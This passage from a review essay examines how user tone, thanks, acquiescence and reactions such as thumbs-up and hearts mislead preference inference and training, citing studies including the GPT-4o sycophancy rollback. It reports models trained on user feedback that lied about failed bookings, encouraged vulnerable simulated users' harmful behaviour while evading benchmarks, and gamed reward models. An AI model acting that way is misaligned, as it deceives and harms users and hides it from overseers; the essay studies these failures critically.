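The experiment has other limits. The users were simulated with the randomness removed from their behaviour, so they repeated themselves in a way that people would not. A March 2023 version of GPT-4 played every role. Some of the users' wording also hinted at their motives. The rude altruist called the offer generous, and the obsequious egoist spoke of having considered "the most advantageous outcome for myself". These hints should have made the task easier, so users who hid their motives better might have slowed the assistant more. No replication with people or newer models appears to have been published. The experiment is therefore good evidence that tone can interfere with this kind of inference, but it doesn't show how large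 the effect is in current assistants.

Fränken and colleagues call the users' policy both a norm and a preference, but their design can't separate the two because the simulated users follow instructions. The difference matters when circumstances change. In another condition, the assistant learned a selfish policy from games about dollars and then had to divide medicine measured in grams. Its offers moved strongly towards its starting assumption, which the researchers had set to altruistic. They count this as a failure to generalize. But real people who are greedy about money may well follow a different rule for medicine, and the games about dollars provide no evidence about whether they do.

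### How tone changes the answer

Users react differently to the same answer, but their manner also affects which answer they get. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human–AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner, 2026) examines this effect, first with people and then with simulations.

One study used 30 existing dialogues in which people cooked from a recipe with the help of a chat assistant, secretly played by a human operator. A linguist marked requests, thanks, praise and similar features in each message, and an algorithm grouped the users by how often these features appeared. Sixteen users were "hyper-efficient" and tended to type things like "next". Six were "engagement-seeking" and asked many questions with moderate courtesy. Seven were consistently "polite and engaged", and one was "hyperpolite", the only participant who apologized to the assistant. Nearly half of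 the participants were fairly courteous, compared with about 6% of conversations on Claude.ai. Taking part in a study and following a recipe step by step may have made them more sociable.

The researchers then simulated 18,000 conversations. One language model played a user from one of the four groups, or an impolite user the researchers invented, and one of three fairly small models played the assistant. The researchers counted the words and separate facts each assistant gave per step of the recipe.

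| Simulated user | DeepSeek (8B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Qwen 2.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyper-efficient | 43 words, 1.59 facts | 43 words, 1.87 facts | 30 words, 1.46 facts |
| Polite and engaged | 50 words, 1.87 facts | 53 words, 2.03 facts | 38 words, 1.68 facts |
| Impolite | 66 words, 1.73 facts | 63 words, 2.11 facts | 44 words, 1.63 facts |
| Hyperpolite | 70 words, 2.03 facts | 68 words, 2.11 facts | 53 words, 1.93 facts |
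| Engagement-seeking | 77 words, 2.16 facts | 70 words, 2.26 facts | 58 words, 2.02 facts |

Engagement-seeking users got 63% to 89% more words than hyper-efficient ones, but only 21% to 38% more facts. Impolite users got 16% to 32% more words than polite and engaged ones, for about the same number of facts. (One summary sentence in the paper has impolite users typically getting shorter answers than polite ones, but the figures show the opposite for all three models.)

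Tone probably doesn't account for all of this. The engagement-seeking users were meant to ask more questions, which would add words because the figures are totals for each step. The comparison between polite and impolite users is somewhat less confounded, but impolite users also complained that answers were irrelevant, which can prompt longer replies. The fact counts are also approximate. A language model produced them, and they correlated with human counts at 0.70, only slightly below the agreement of 0.73 between two human counters. Larger models might respond to tone less, or differently.

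Even so, a modest effect of this kind is enough to make users' reactions hard to compare. Suppose two users both want answers of about 60 words. The assistant gives the curt user 43 words, so she asks for more detail, and gives the chatty user 77, so he asks for something shorter. If it treats these requests as evidence of general preferences, it will record that she likes long answers and he likes short ones, although both want the same length. With more users, it would find that curt people seem to want detail and chatty people brevity, a pattern produced by its own differences in answer length.

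If polite users get more useful answers, some of their extra thanks reflect real satisfaction, so an assistant that discounts all the extra thanks as good manners will underrate those answers. To separate the two effects, it has to know which answer each user was reacting to, or show the same answers to polite and less polite users. Rewriting messages to remove their tone, which a later section covers, would not be enough, because the answers would still have differed.

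### Users who go along

Some users agree with whatever the assistant proposes. Survey researchers call this acquiescence, a tendency to answer "yes" or "agree" regardless of the question. It can mislead an assistant more than courtesy does, because it leads users to state preferences they don't hold, whereas courtesy may only soften the wording.

Suppose 40% of users like detailed plans and 60% like short ones, but 30% of each group say yes to anything. If the assistant asks whether they would like a detailed plan, 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 58%, say yes. If it asks about a short plan, 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 72%, say yes. Either answer alone would suggest that most users like the plan they were asked about. The two percentages add up to 130%, and the excess over 100% is the share of users who say yes to anything. This calculation assumes that everyone likes exactly one kind of plan and that the other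 users answer honestly, but it shows why survey designers often ask the same thing in opposite ways.

A single user's no can be much stronger evidence of their preferences than a yes. Suppose a user who likes detailed plans always says yes when offered one, and a user who doesn't says yes 30% of the time. A yes is then only about 3.3 times as likely from a user who likes detailed plans, while a no shows that the user doesn't. If a user says yes to every question, the assistant should also suspect a habit, as with a user who habitually says thanks.

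People may also be reluctant to criticize a computer directly. Research on how people treat machines often starts from the "computers are social actors" theory of Clifford Nass and colleagues. As *Agentic Large Language Models* summarizes it, people tend to apply ordinary social rules to a computer even when they know it is not a person. In *Are People Polite to Computers?*, Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) had people work with a computer and then rate its performance. People gave more favourable ratings when the same computer asked for them than when a different computer or a paper questionnaire did.

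The effect may not have lasted. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023), a direct replication of the theory's original study, found that people no longer treated a desktop computer as if it were human. Heyselaar suggests that the theory may apply only to technology that is still new. The bluntness of users on Claude.ai suggests that most people don't feel obliged to be courteous to AI assistants, even though assistants are newer than desktop computers and hold conversations. Some users clearly treat the assistant as a person, as the hyperpolite cook did. When an assistant asks such a user whether its answer was helpful, it is in the same position as the computer in the 1999 experiment.

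Users can also go along by taking the first answer and leaving. Beshears and colleagues list such passive choice among the reasons why revealed and actual preferences differ. Most users, however, are evidently not passive. In the Claude study, Shao and colleagues classified what users did with the assistant's output and found that they took it as it was in 21% of conversations about trivial tasks and 13% of those about high-stakes ones. They reworked it in 46% to 60% of conversations, depending on the stakes.

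But the passive minority is hard to interpret. The definition of direct use includes people who thank Claude and signal that they are done, as the student with the unwanted timetable did. Shao and colleagues note that users may still edit the output after the conversation ends, when their edits aren't logged. Visible rejection was rare, at 1% to 2%. Almost everyone may have found something useful in the answers, or people who find nothing useful may seldom show it.

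Some users also left the decision to the assistant when something went wrong. They gave terse commands, expressed vague dissatisfaction or chose "no preference" when the assistant offered options, then accepted its solution with little criticism. An assistant could easily record "no preference" as a fact about the user, when it may only mean that the user was tired of answering questions or didn't know enough to choose.

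Some groups of users accept answers more readily than others. In a comparison of 19 countries, users in countries that scored higher on a national index of AI readiness tended to use answers directly less often (correlation −0.46) and ask for explanations more often (0.54). With so few countries, these correlations are rough, and they don't explain why the habits differ. But an assistant that counted direct use as approval would conclude that users in less prepared countries were more satisfied, when they may just question its answers less.

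### From writing style to group to preference

Norms of courtesy differ between groups. Elsweiler and colleagues review studies in which British speakers use "please" routinely, while Americans often avoid it, particularly when one person has power over the other. British students write to their lecturers more deferentially than Australian students, who address theirs as equals. One thesis found that women tended to hedge their requests to ChatGPT, while men tended to ask directly. An assistant that judges satisfaction by courtesy, and expects the same amount from everyone, will tend to rate British users as more satisfied than American users who liked the answers just as much.

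Automatic measures of politeness may not account for cultural differences. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a study in which a standard metric rated 84.5% of a model's responses as polite, but only 41.7% counted as culturally correct. A metric that misses cultural errors in a model's responses may well be inaccurate for users from the same culture.

Writing style can also mislead a model if it infers from the style which group the user belongs to, then attributes to the user the preferences it associates with that group. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) measured this with about 120,000 generated requests to seven models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The requests asked for advice on American universities or on neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. Some stated the user's race, others mentioned something associated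 with a racial group or used features of its dialect, and a baseline set gave no clue. The researchers then used government statistics to calculate the average share of the user's racial group in the recommended places.

When users stated their race, the models recommended places where more people of that race lived or studied, except for White users, whose recommendations hardly changed. Mentioning something associated with a group had a smaller but consistent effect. Dialect had a minimal effect, which was only occasionally statistically significant. This evidence suggests that the details users mention are a bigger risk than their phrasing.

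Dialect did seem to affect how the models explained their recommendations. Kantharuban and colleagues looked for the words most strongly associated with each group in answers to requests that differed only in dialect. All the users had described the same concern about cost, but the explanations emphasized lenient admissions for Hispanic users and part-time work for Black users. The users also had the same transport constraints, but Black users read more about subways and buses, Hispanic users about bike lanes, and Asian users about access by car. Some of these differences may be chance, since a search for the words that differ most between groups will always find some. Still, the models appear to have added preferences based on the users' group to the needs the users had stated.

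With every clue removed, the baseline recommendations still resembled those for White users, so a model without information about the user seems to default to a particular kind of user rather than give neutral advice. When the researchers asked whether race had influenced the recommendations, the models' answers did not disclose that it had. Users might correct this assumption if they could see it, but they had little chance of finding out about it.

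Even users who stated their race and wanted it considered often got stereotyped recommendations. The neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended to Black users were home to 7.8% of the Black population of the cities involved, while those that Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended were home to over 50%. A model that gives everyone in a group the same few recommendations has learned little about any of them, because people in a group differ from one another.

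These models are old, but researchers still study the problem. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) examines how stereotypes shape the way models personalize their answers without being asked to.

A simple calculation shows how little an assistant can properly conclude from such a clue. If the clue matters only because of the group it points to, then:

*P(preference | clue) = Σ P(preference | group) × P(group | clue)*

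The probability that a user has a preference is the sum, over the groups they might belong to, of the probability that they belong to the group times the share of its members with that preference. For example, if 60% of one group and 50% of everyone else want to live near a subway station, and a turn of phrase makes it 70% likely that the user belongs to that group, the probability that the user wants a station nearby is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 57%. Without the clue, it would have been between 50% and 60%, so the clue changes the estimate by at most 7 percentage points, which is too little to justify writing "prefers public transport" in the user profile.

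More messages in the same style don't help much. They can make the assistant certain of the user's group, but that raises the probability from 57% to at most 60%, which is the group average, and the user may be nothing like the average. A single statement from the user, such as "I drive to work", would be more informative than any number of these clues.

Guesses about expertise and fluency have the same weakness. Šekrst and Karlić give "translate song" as an example of an incomplete request. It might come from an experienced user who knows that two words are enough, or from a beginner in English who can't write more. The experienced user may want only the translation, while the beginner may want an explanation in simple language. Specific requests are ambiguous too. In the Claude study, requests were about 21% more specific in high-stakes tasks than in trivial ones, so a specific request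 may mean that the task matters to the user, whatever their expertise. The same person could look like a novice when asking for a dinner recipe and an expert when asking about a contract.

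## Thanks, complaints and reactions as training signals

Developers can use logged conversations to improve a model without asking users for ratings. They search the logs for implicit feedback, meaning signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in a user's later messages, and label each sign positive or negative. They then train the model to give more answers like those users praised and fewer like those they complained about. Developers using this method would count the student who wrote "Great, thanks!" and discarded the timetable as satisfied, and would train the model to write timetables that fill other users' evenings too.

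In 2024, Shachar Don-Yehiya, Leshem Choshen and Omri Abend sorted this feedback into five types. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) uses their scheme. The last column of the table gives another reason a user might write the same message.

| Type of feedback | What the user does | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Positive feedback | Praises the answer | Courtesy, or a wish to encourage the model |
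| Rephrasing | Rewords the request to get a better answer | The first request was unclear |
| Pointing out an error without correcting it | Indicates only that the answer is wrong | The user is mistaken |
| Pointing out an error and correcting it | Explains how to fix the answer | The user has thought of a new requirement |
| Asking for clarification | Asks for information missing from the answer | The answer made the user curious |

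All the types except praise count as negative. Studies also define the types differently. Liu and colleagues count a request for missing information as asking for clarification, while Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, apply that label to expressions of doubt, such as "Are you sure?" Their labelling instructions list "Great, thanks" as positive feedback.

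### How often users give feedback

Liu and colleagues read 109 conversations and labelled every user message after the first. Of these conversations, 34 came from WildChat and 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a website where people compare anonymous models. In both samples, praise was rare and negative feedback was frequent, especially late in a conversation. In the LMSYS sample, 58% of users' second messages contained some kind of feedback, as did 96% of messages from the fifth onwards. In WildChat, the figures were 88% and 99%.

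These rates are too high to apply to conversations in general. The LMSYS sample came from the 2024 study, which had collected conversations in which it found feedback, and every conversation in both samples had at least two user messages. The definition of feedback is also broad, and WildFeedback found feedback far less often with its own rules.

A definition this broad makes the negative label less informative. If nearly every late message counts as feedback, and most feedback counts as negative, the label mostly shows that the conversation continued. Users also continue when things are going well. One wrote "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step", which the researchers counted as both praise and negative feedback. Training a model away from every answer that drew such a follow-up would discourage many answers that users liked enough to build on.

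People can apply the labels fairly consistently. Two of the researchers independently labelled about half of the conversations. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.74 for positive, negative or no feedback and 0.60 for the finer types.

Automatic labelling worked much worse. GPT-4o-mini found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and only 61% of the messages it flagged contained any. By the researchers' counts, about 83% of the messages in the sample contained feedback, so flagging messages at random would have been right more often. The published figures may contain an error, because they show a lower accuracy for two labels than for three, which is impossible if both come from the same set of answers. Developers with millions of conversations can't label them by hand, so they would have to rely on automatic labels, and errors of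 this size would end up in the training data.

### Praise for compliance

Liu and colleagues used the automatic labels to examine which requests lead to praise. They drew 1,000 messages that led to positive feedback, 1,000 that led to negative feedback and 1,000 at random from each collection, and scored them all with a toxicity detector. The messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others in both collections. When they read examples, they found that users tended to praise the model for going along with improper requests.

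In the LMSYS collection, many users who praised the model were trying to talk it out of its safety rules and used praise to encourage it to go further. Their praise is therefore poor evidence of the previous answer's quality. Requests that led to praise had the lowest average quality in LMSYS but the highest in WildChat, perhaps because WildChat users were praising good answers to clear and challenging questions. Praise can thus mean different things in different collections, depending on why people were using the model.

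This confound differs from courtesy because someone who praises the model for a forbidden answer usually does want such answers, so the assistant would be right about that user's preference. The harm comes from training, which applies that preference to everyone else. However, the measured difference in toxicity was small and was based on the unreliable automatic labels.

Refusals probably explain little of the negative feedback. They made up less than 3% of answers in every group, and within each collection they were about as common among answers users praised as among answers users complained about.

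### What training on the feedback achieved

Liu and colleagues then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on feedback from the logs. The simplest method was Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only single answers marked good or bad. KTO makes the good answers more likely and the bad ones less likely, while keeping the model close to its starting point.

The other methods replaced the original answers with new ones from GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, and trained the small models to imitate the new answers. In one version, GPT-4o-mini received only the user's request. In another, it also received the original answer and the user's complaint. GPT-4 scored the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions, and on 500 longer and more complex requests from WildBench. The table shows the scores after training on WildChat, where higher is better.

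| Training method | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Towards praised answers, away from criticized ones | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| New answers that take the complaint into account | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

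Training towards praise and away from criticism helped Mistral on both tests, but made Vicuna slightly worse on WildBench. With the LMSYS conversations, Vicuna's WildBench score fell further, to 21.3, and Mistral's hardly changed. Imitating GPT-4o-mini worked better for Mistral even when the requests were random, so most of that gain came from the stronger model and did not require feedback.

Using the content of the complaints produced the highest MT-Bench scores in the table, but the lowest WildBench scores of the three methods that used new answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already well specified, and that a model trained to guess unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

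Individual preferences may also have contributed. Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. If developers treat a vegan recipe as the correct answer to the original request, they teach the model to apply one person's diet to everyone. A judge who sees only the original request has no reason to prefer that recipe and may reasonably mark it down.

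### Whether complaints help a model correct itself

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that user feedback is more useful than these results suggest, because the models that judge the answers often miss the improvement. To test this without training a model, they had a large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B, revise answers once with the user's feedback and once without it. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then checked whether each revision had solved the problem.

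The first experiment used answers with known errors. The researchers took good answers to 500 hard questions, such as software and mathematics problems, and had a model corrupt each answer in four ways, for example by reversing cause and effect or deleting a crucial detail. The model also wrote the kind of short complaint that a user might send. Without a complaint, the large model fixed 86.3% of the errors and the small model fixed 49.2%. With a complaint that explained the fix, they fixed 95.6% and 80.8%. Even a bare complaint such as "Wrong." raised the rate by about 3 percentage points for the large model and 10 for the small one.

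The second experiment used 1,000 real complaints from public logs. The large model solved the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it, and the small model in 53% and 26%. But when the judge compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint, it usually preferred the one written without feedback. For the large model, it chose that revision in 55.4% of cases and the other in 32.5%, and called the rest ties.

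A preference of this kind isn't always a mistake, since a revision can improve an answer in other ways. The researchers looked at the 215 cases in which the large model solved the problem only with the complaint. The judge chose the corrected answer in only 34.0% of them. For the small model, it did so in 54.0% of 274 such cases.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspect that a model has trouble judging the same errors that it has trouble fixing. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash judge Qwen's revisions of the deliberately corrupted answers. Gemini chose the corrected revision 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix the error without the complaint, and 72.2% of the time when it had needed the complaint. Revisions made without feedback also changed the style more, including tone and formatting, which the judges seemed to favor.

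The results on real complaints are less certain than those on inserted errors. The judge counted a problem as solved if the revision addressed the complaint, but the model had seen the complaint before writing only one of the two revisions. A revision that fixed a different fault would count as a failure. Human labels for 63 of the real cases agreed only weakly with the judge's verdicts (kappa 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the inserted errors). This may exaggerate the disagreement, because kappa can be low when nearly all cases receive the same verdict, even if most labels match.

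The 34.0% figure has the same weakness, because it depends on the judge correctly identifying which revision solved the problem. That check was much more reliable with the inserted errors, where the judge chose the corrected answer in 54.6% of cases for the large model and about 81% for the small one. Judges seem to miss improvements that come from feedback, but probably less often than the results on real complaints suggest.

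Before using the real complaints, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model remove those that would not apply to all future users asking the same question. The model kept 47.9% of them, and a human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of its decisions in a sample of 165. Some of the discarded complaints were probably too vague to use, but others, like the request for a vegan recipe, expressed personal preferences. A personalized assistant needs these preferences, but they are unwanted when training a general model. A developer who pools all the complaints therefore mixes corrections that everyone would welcome with preferences that only some users share.

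The two studies are more compatible than their titles suggest. Liu and colleagues show that simple training on automatically labelled praise and complaints doesn't reliably improve small models, at least when other models score the results. Don-Yehiya and colleagues show that complaints often contain information a model can use to correct its answer, and that automatic scoring can fail to detect the correction. They expect the benefit to carry over to training but did not test this. They also excluded positive feedback, so their results provide no support for training on thanks.

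### Thumbs-up and other reactions

Companies can also log reactions such as hearts and thumbs-up, which are easier to count than remarks in a conversation but not necessarily easier to interpret. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the models behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's team trained models to predict user signals, including hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down and whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. The team then found several reasons not to optimize these predictions directly.

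Users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question but gave one to the answer that followed. Suppose that answering a vague request immediately satisfies 50% of users, while asking a clarifying question first satisfies 90%, and that one in ten satisfied users gives a thumbs-up, always to the answer. Immediate answers then get a thumbs-up 5% of the time and clarifying questions never do, even though asking first raises the share of users who give one to 9%. If each message is scored only by the reaction to it, a model trained on those scores will learn to skip the question.

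Thumbs-up also tended to come at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and good wishes. Users were then reacting to a friendly goodbye, even if what pleased them was something the assistant had written much earlier. Training on these reactions teaches a model to treat goodbyes as good answers, which Nie and colleagues compare to sycophancy in ChatGPT.

The prediction models also gave too much weight to the mood of earlier turns. If a user has been cheerful for ten messages, a model can predict a thumbs-up fairly well without using the latest answer. The models could similarly rely on the type of conversation, because the ratio of positive to negative reactions varied between, for example, romantic role-play and image generation.

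These biases probably cause different problems. When developers compare several possible answers to the same message, the topic and the user's earlier mood are the same for every answer. An error that depends only on these makes the predictions look more accurate than they are, but it doesn't change which answer scores highest. Ignoring clarifying questions and rewarding goodbyes can change which answer scores highest.

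Nie and colleagues do not say how large any of these biases were, and their report describes one engineering team's experience rather than a measurement. The team's goal was also engagement, meaning how many people used the characters and how much. Users may chat for longer than they would endorse on reflection, so even an unbiased prediction of engagement would not be a prediction of held preferences.

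The team used predicted thumbs-up and continued conversation only as additional scores when selecting training examples, partly because of a failed release. Its main reward models, trained on annotators' preferences, normally favoured a new version over the previous one in 50% to 65% of comparisons on users' messages. For version 12, the figure was 70.7%. But in a week-long A/B test, active users engaged 2.9% less with version 12 than with the previous version, while the share of users who were active hardly changed. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning that a model has learned to score well on the reward model instead of satisfying users.

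Nie and colleagues also deleted all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so emojis could no longer affect the reward. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because language models copy the style of the conversation so far. A user's style can therefore influence the answers even if it has no direct effect on the reward.

### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

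Another Meta team did optimize a reaction directly. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict whether users of the Meta AI chatbot would react to an answer with a heart, which they call a "love" reaction. Only about 0.1% of answers received one. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. When the share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of returning were 8% higher. This is a correlation, and people who like the chatbot may be more inclined both to return and to give hearts.

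Across ten versions of the chatbot, the prediction model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in the rate of hearts. But a model can predict hearts by learning when people are affectionate or polite, so an accurate predictor may still be a poor measure of quality. For example, the prediction model sometimes penalized valid refusals, because users seldom give a heart to an assistant that turns them down. Filtering the training data for safety barely reduced this bias, so the team relied on a separate safety reward to counteract it.

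Han and colleagues then trained two versions of the chatbot to maximize a reward that combined this prediction with helpfulness and safety. They compared both with a version trained without using hearts, in an A/B test with at least a million messages for each version.

| | No weight on hearts | Moderate weight | High weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
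| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness scores come from a reward model trained on annotators' choices. The hearts come from real users, but with the high weight they increased only from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 answers, which is small in absolute terms. The researchers also treated every message as independent in their statistical test, although they had assigned whole users to each version and one user can send many messages. This makes the results look more certain than they are. The 28% increase would probably remain significant under a stricter test, but the 9.7% increase (p = 0.034) may not.

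The most visible side effect was that the chatbot learned to say goodbye more often. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as an average message to get a heart, because users often gave hearts when they were leaving. With the high weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye in reply after reply to a user who was still typing.

However, these goodbyes explain little of the increase in hearts. If messages with "bye" remained twice as likely to get a heart, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase total hearts by only about 2%. Most of the 28% must have come from something else, probably the warmer and more cheerful tone that Han and colleagues noticed throughout. The increase was largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where many users may want such a tone. The data don't show which users wanted it and which were returning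 a friendly gesture.

Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions at the end of their answers. Some of these questions were stock phrases such as "How can I help you further?", which few users will miss. But an assistant that asks fewer questions has fewer chances to learn what a user wants, so training on reactions can reduce the evidence available for later inferences.

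### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A similar signal contributed to a well-known failure at OpenAI. On 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

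The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the company concluded that its changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had already admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

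OpenAI had some warning before the release. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, some testers felt that the model was slightly "off". Their instructions covered tone and style but not sycophancy. Users in A/B tests responded well to the new model, and OpenAI released it.

The A/B tests were a weak safeguard because they probably shared a bias with the training signal. If flattery makes people more likely to give a thumbs-up, training on thumbs-up produces a flattering model, and that model will also do well in a test of whether users like it. More participants would have made the result more convincing without removing the bias. There were far fewer testers, but their doubts were better evidence because they were examining the model's behaviour rather than reacting to its compliments.

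This explanation comes from OpenAI, and a single release can't show how much of the sycophancy was due to the thumbs. But it is consistent with Han and colleagues' controlled comparison, in which weighting hearts more heavily produced a warmer but less helpful chatbot. The next section covers whether people reward agreement when they compare answers side by side, as paid raters do.

### Simulated users who reward harmful answers

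Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had anticipated such failures in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, now an old and small model, on feedback from users simulated by other language models. In each round of training, the assistant talked to the simulated users, the users rated its answers, and the researchers used KTO to train the assistant on the ratings.

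In one setting, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and gave poor ratings if the assistant mentioned it, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful desire, such as using drugs again, and rewarded it for encouraging them. The original model had almost always responded responsibly, but within a few rounds of training it began to encourage the users.

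Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy users so that most gave good ratings to good advice and only 2% rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour. The assistant learned to recognize these 2% from the information about them in the conversation and to encourage their harmful behaviour, while still giving the others appropriate advice. The background information made the vulnerable users easy to spot by describing them as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, but the assistant also targeted them when the researchers left these descriptions out.

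Averages can hide such behaviour. If an assistant gives harmful advice to only 2% of users, the overall rate of harmful advice rises by just 2 percentage points. A test whose prompts contain no signs of a vulnerable user may find no change. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% vulnerable users.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour had limited success. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce it in the therapy chatbot, even when they made up 75% of the data, though it improved the model's benchmark scores. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training often helped. But in the booking setting, the assistant stopped lying about the booking and instead learned to talk users out of making one, which the filter was less likely to catch.

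The experiment shows what a model can learn if some users reward harmful answers. It doesn't show how many real users do, because the researchers decided how the simulated ones would respond. They also acknowledge that one setting was unrealistic. In it, users who followed harmful advice had a good experience and then rated the assistant more highly. Later evidence from real users shows milder effects in Meta's chatbot and more worrying ones in the GPT-4o update. However, Han and colleagues broke down their results by type of conversation rather than type of user, so their analysis would not reveal the targeting of a small group.

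Williams and colleagues expect paid raters to be less exposed to this kind of targeting. A model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only the weaknesses that raters have in common. But if an assistant has a profile that describes the user as anxious and eager for reassurance, it can use that description to give better support or to get better ratings, and training on the user's reactions rewards both.

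## Sycophancy in preference data and in personalized assistants

Suppose the student writes a revision plan that leaves out a topic worth a third of the marks, then asks an assistant for comments. One answer praises the plan, and another points out the missing topic. If the student rates the praise higher because it is nicer to read, the rating overstates how useful that answer was. A reward model trained on many such ratings will learn to score praise too highly.

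Sycophancy can also distort what an assistant learns about an individual user, even if nobody rates its answers. If an assistant has concluded that a student likes to revise late, it may call late revision sensible. The student is then more likely to agree, and the assistant may count this agreement as new evidence. Better ratings would not solve this problem, because the assistant's own answers help produce the evidence.

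### Whether raters reward agreement

Researchers had suspected since at least 2021 that training on human judgments would encourage flattery. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for it in five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and in preference data used to train such models. The assistants commented more favourably on an argument when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Developers have since replaced these models, but later studies still cite the analysis of the preference data as evidence that raters reward agreement.

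That analysis used 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's views. A regression then estimated how much each feature contributed to the crowdworkers' choices:

*P(A chosen over B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)*

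Each *φ* is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B does, and 0 if they don't differ. The weight *α* is the strength of the feature's effect, and *σ* turns the sum into a probability (50% when the sum is 0).

The regression predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which answer was chosen, though not always the strongest. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen. But no single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, so if two answers were otherwise alike, the one that matched the user's views would be chosen at most about 56% of the time.

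The reward models used by Meta's team, described in the previous section, normally favoured a new version in 50% to 65% of comparisons. A version that had only become more agreeable could score 56% and easily be mistaken for a modest improvement.

Training can also magnify a small advantage, because it keeps shifting the model towards whatever scores higher. Sharma and colleagues tested this with the reward model for Claude 2. As they optimized answers more strongly, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They also used the reward model to pick the best of many candidate answers, and it picked more truthful ones when they gave it a dialogue in which the user explicitly asked for the truth. The reward model could evidently distinguish truthful answers from pleasing ones, but without that dialogue it did not always score the truthful ones higher.

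The regression's measure of agreement combines the user's beliefs with their preferences, which is a weakness for preference inference. It counts both giving a short answer to a user who asked for one and confirming a user's false belief as agreement, though only the first is a good reason to prefer an answer.

*ELEPHANT* (2025), by Myra Cheng and colleagues, separates some of these behaviours. It studies social sycophancy, defined as protecting a user's self-image more than the situation warrants. The study compares the chosen and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets. The chosen answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language, but they were not significantly more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. Raters thus seem to have rewarded a kind tone, with no clear sign that they rewarded going along with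 a mistaken premise. A later version of the study covers four datasets and again finds more social sycophancy in the chosen answers, but the differences are small.

### When the user is right

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, asked how much of this agreement was a mistake. Because an assistant ought to agree with a user who is right, they counted only inappropriate agreement, in which the assistant endorses a user's claim, preference or view of themselves that it should have corrected, qualified or resisted.

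A language model first labels each claim in the user's message, for example as valid, invalid, contested or impossible to verify. It then scores the answer's agreeability on a seven-step scale from strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). The score and the label together determine whether the agreement was inappropriate. An answer can count as inappropriate agreement even if it contains no praise. In one example, a user asks how vaccines cause autism, and the answer calls the science complex and still debated. The researchers count this as implicit agreement because it treats a settled question as open.

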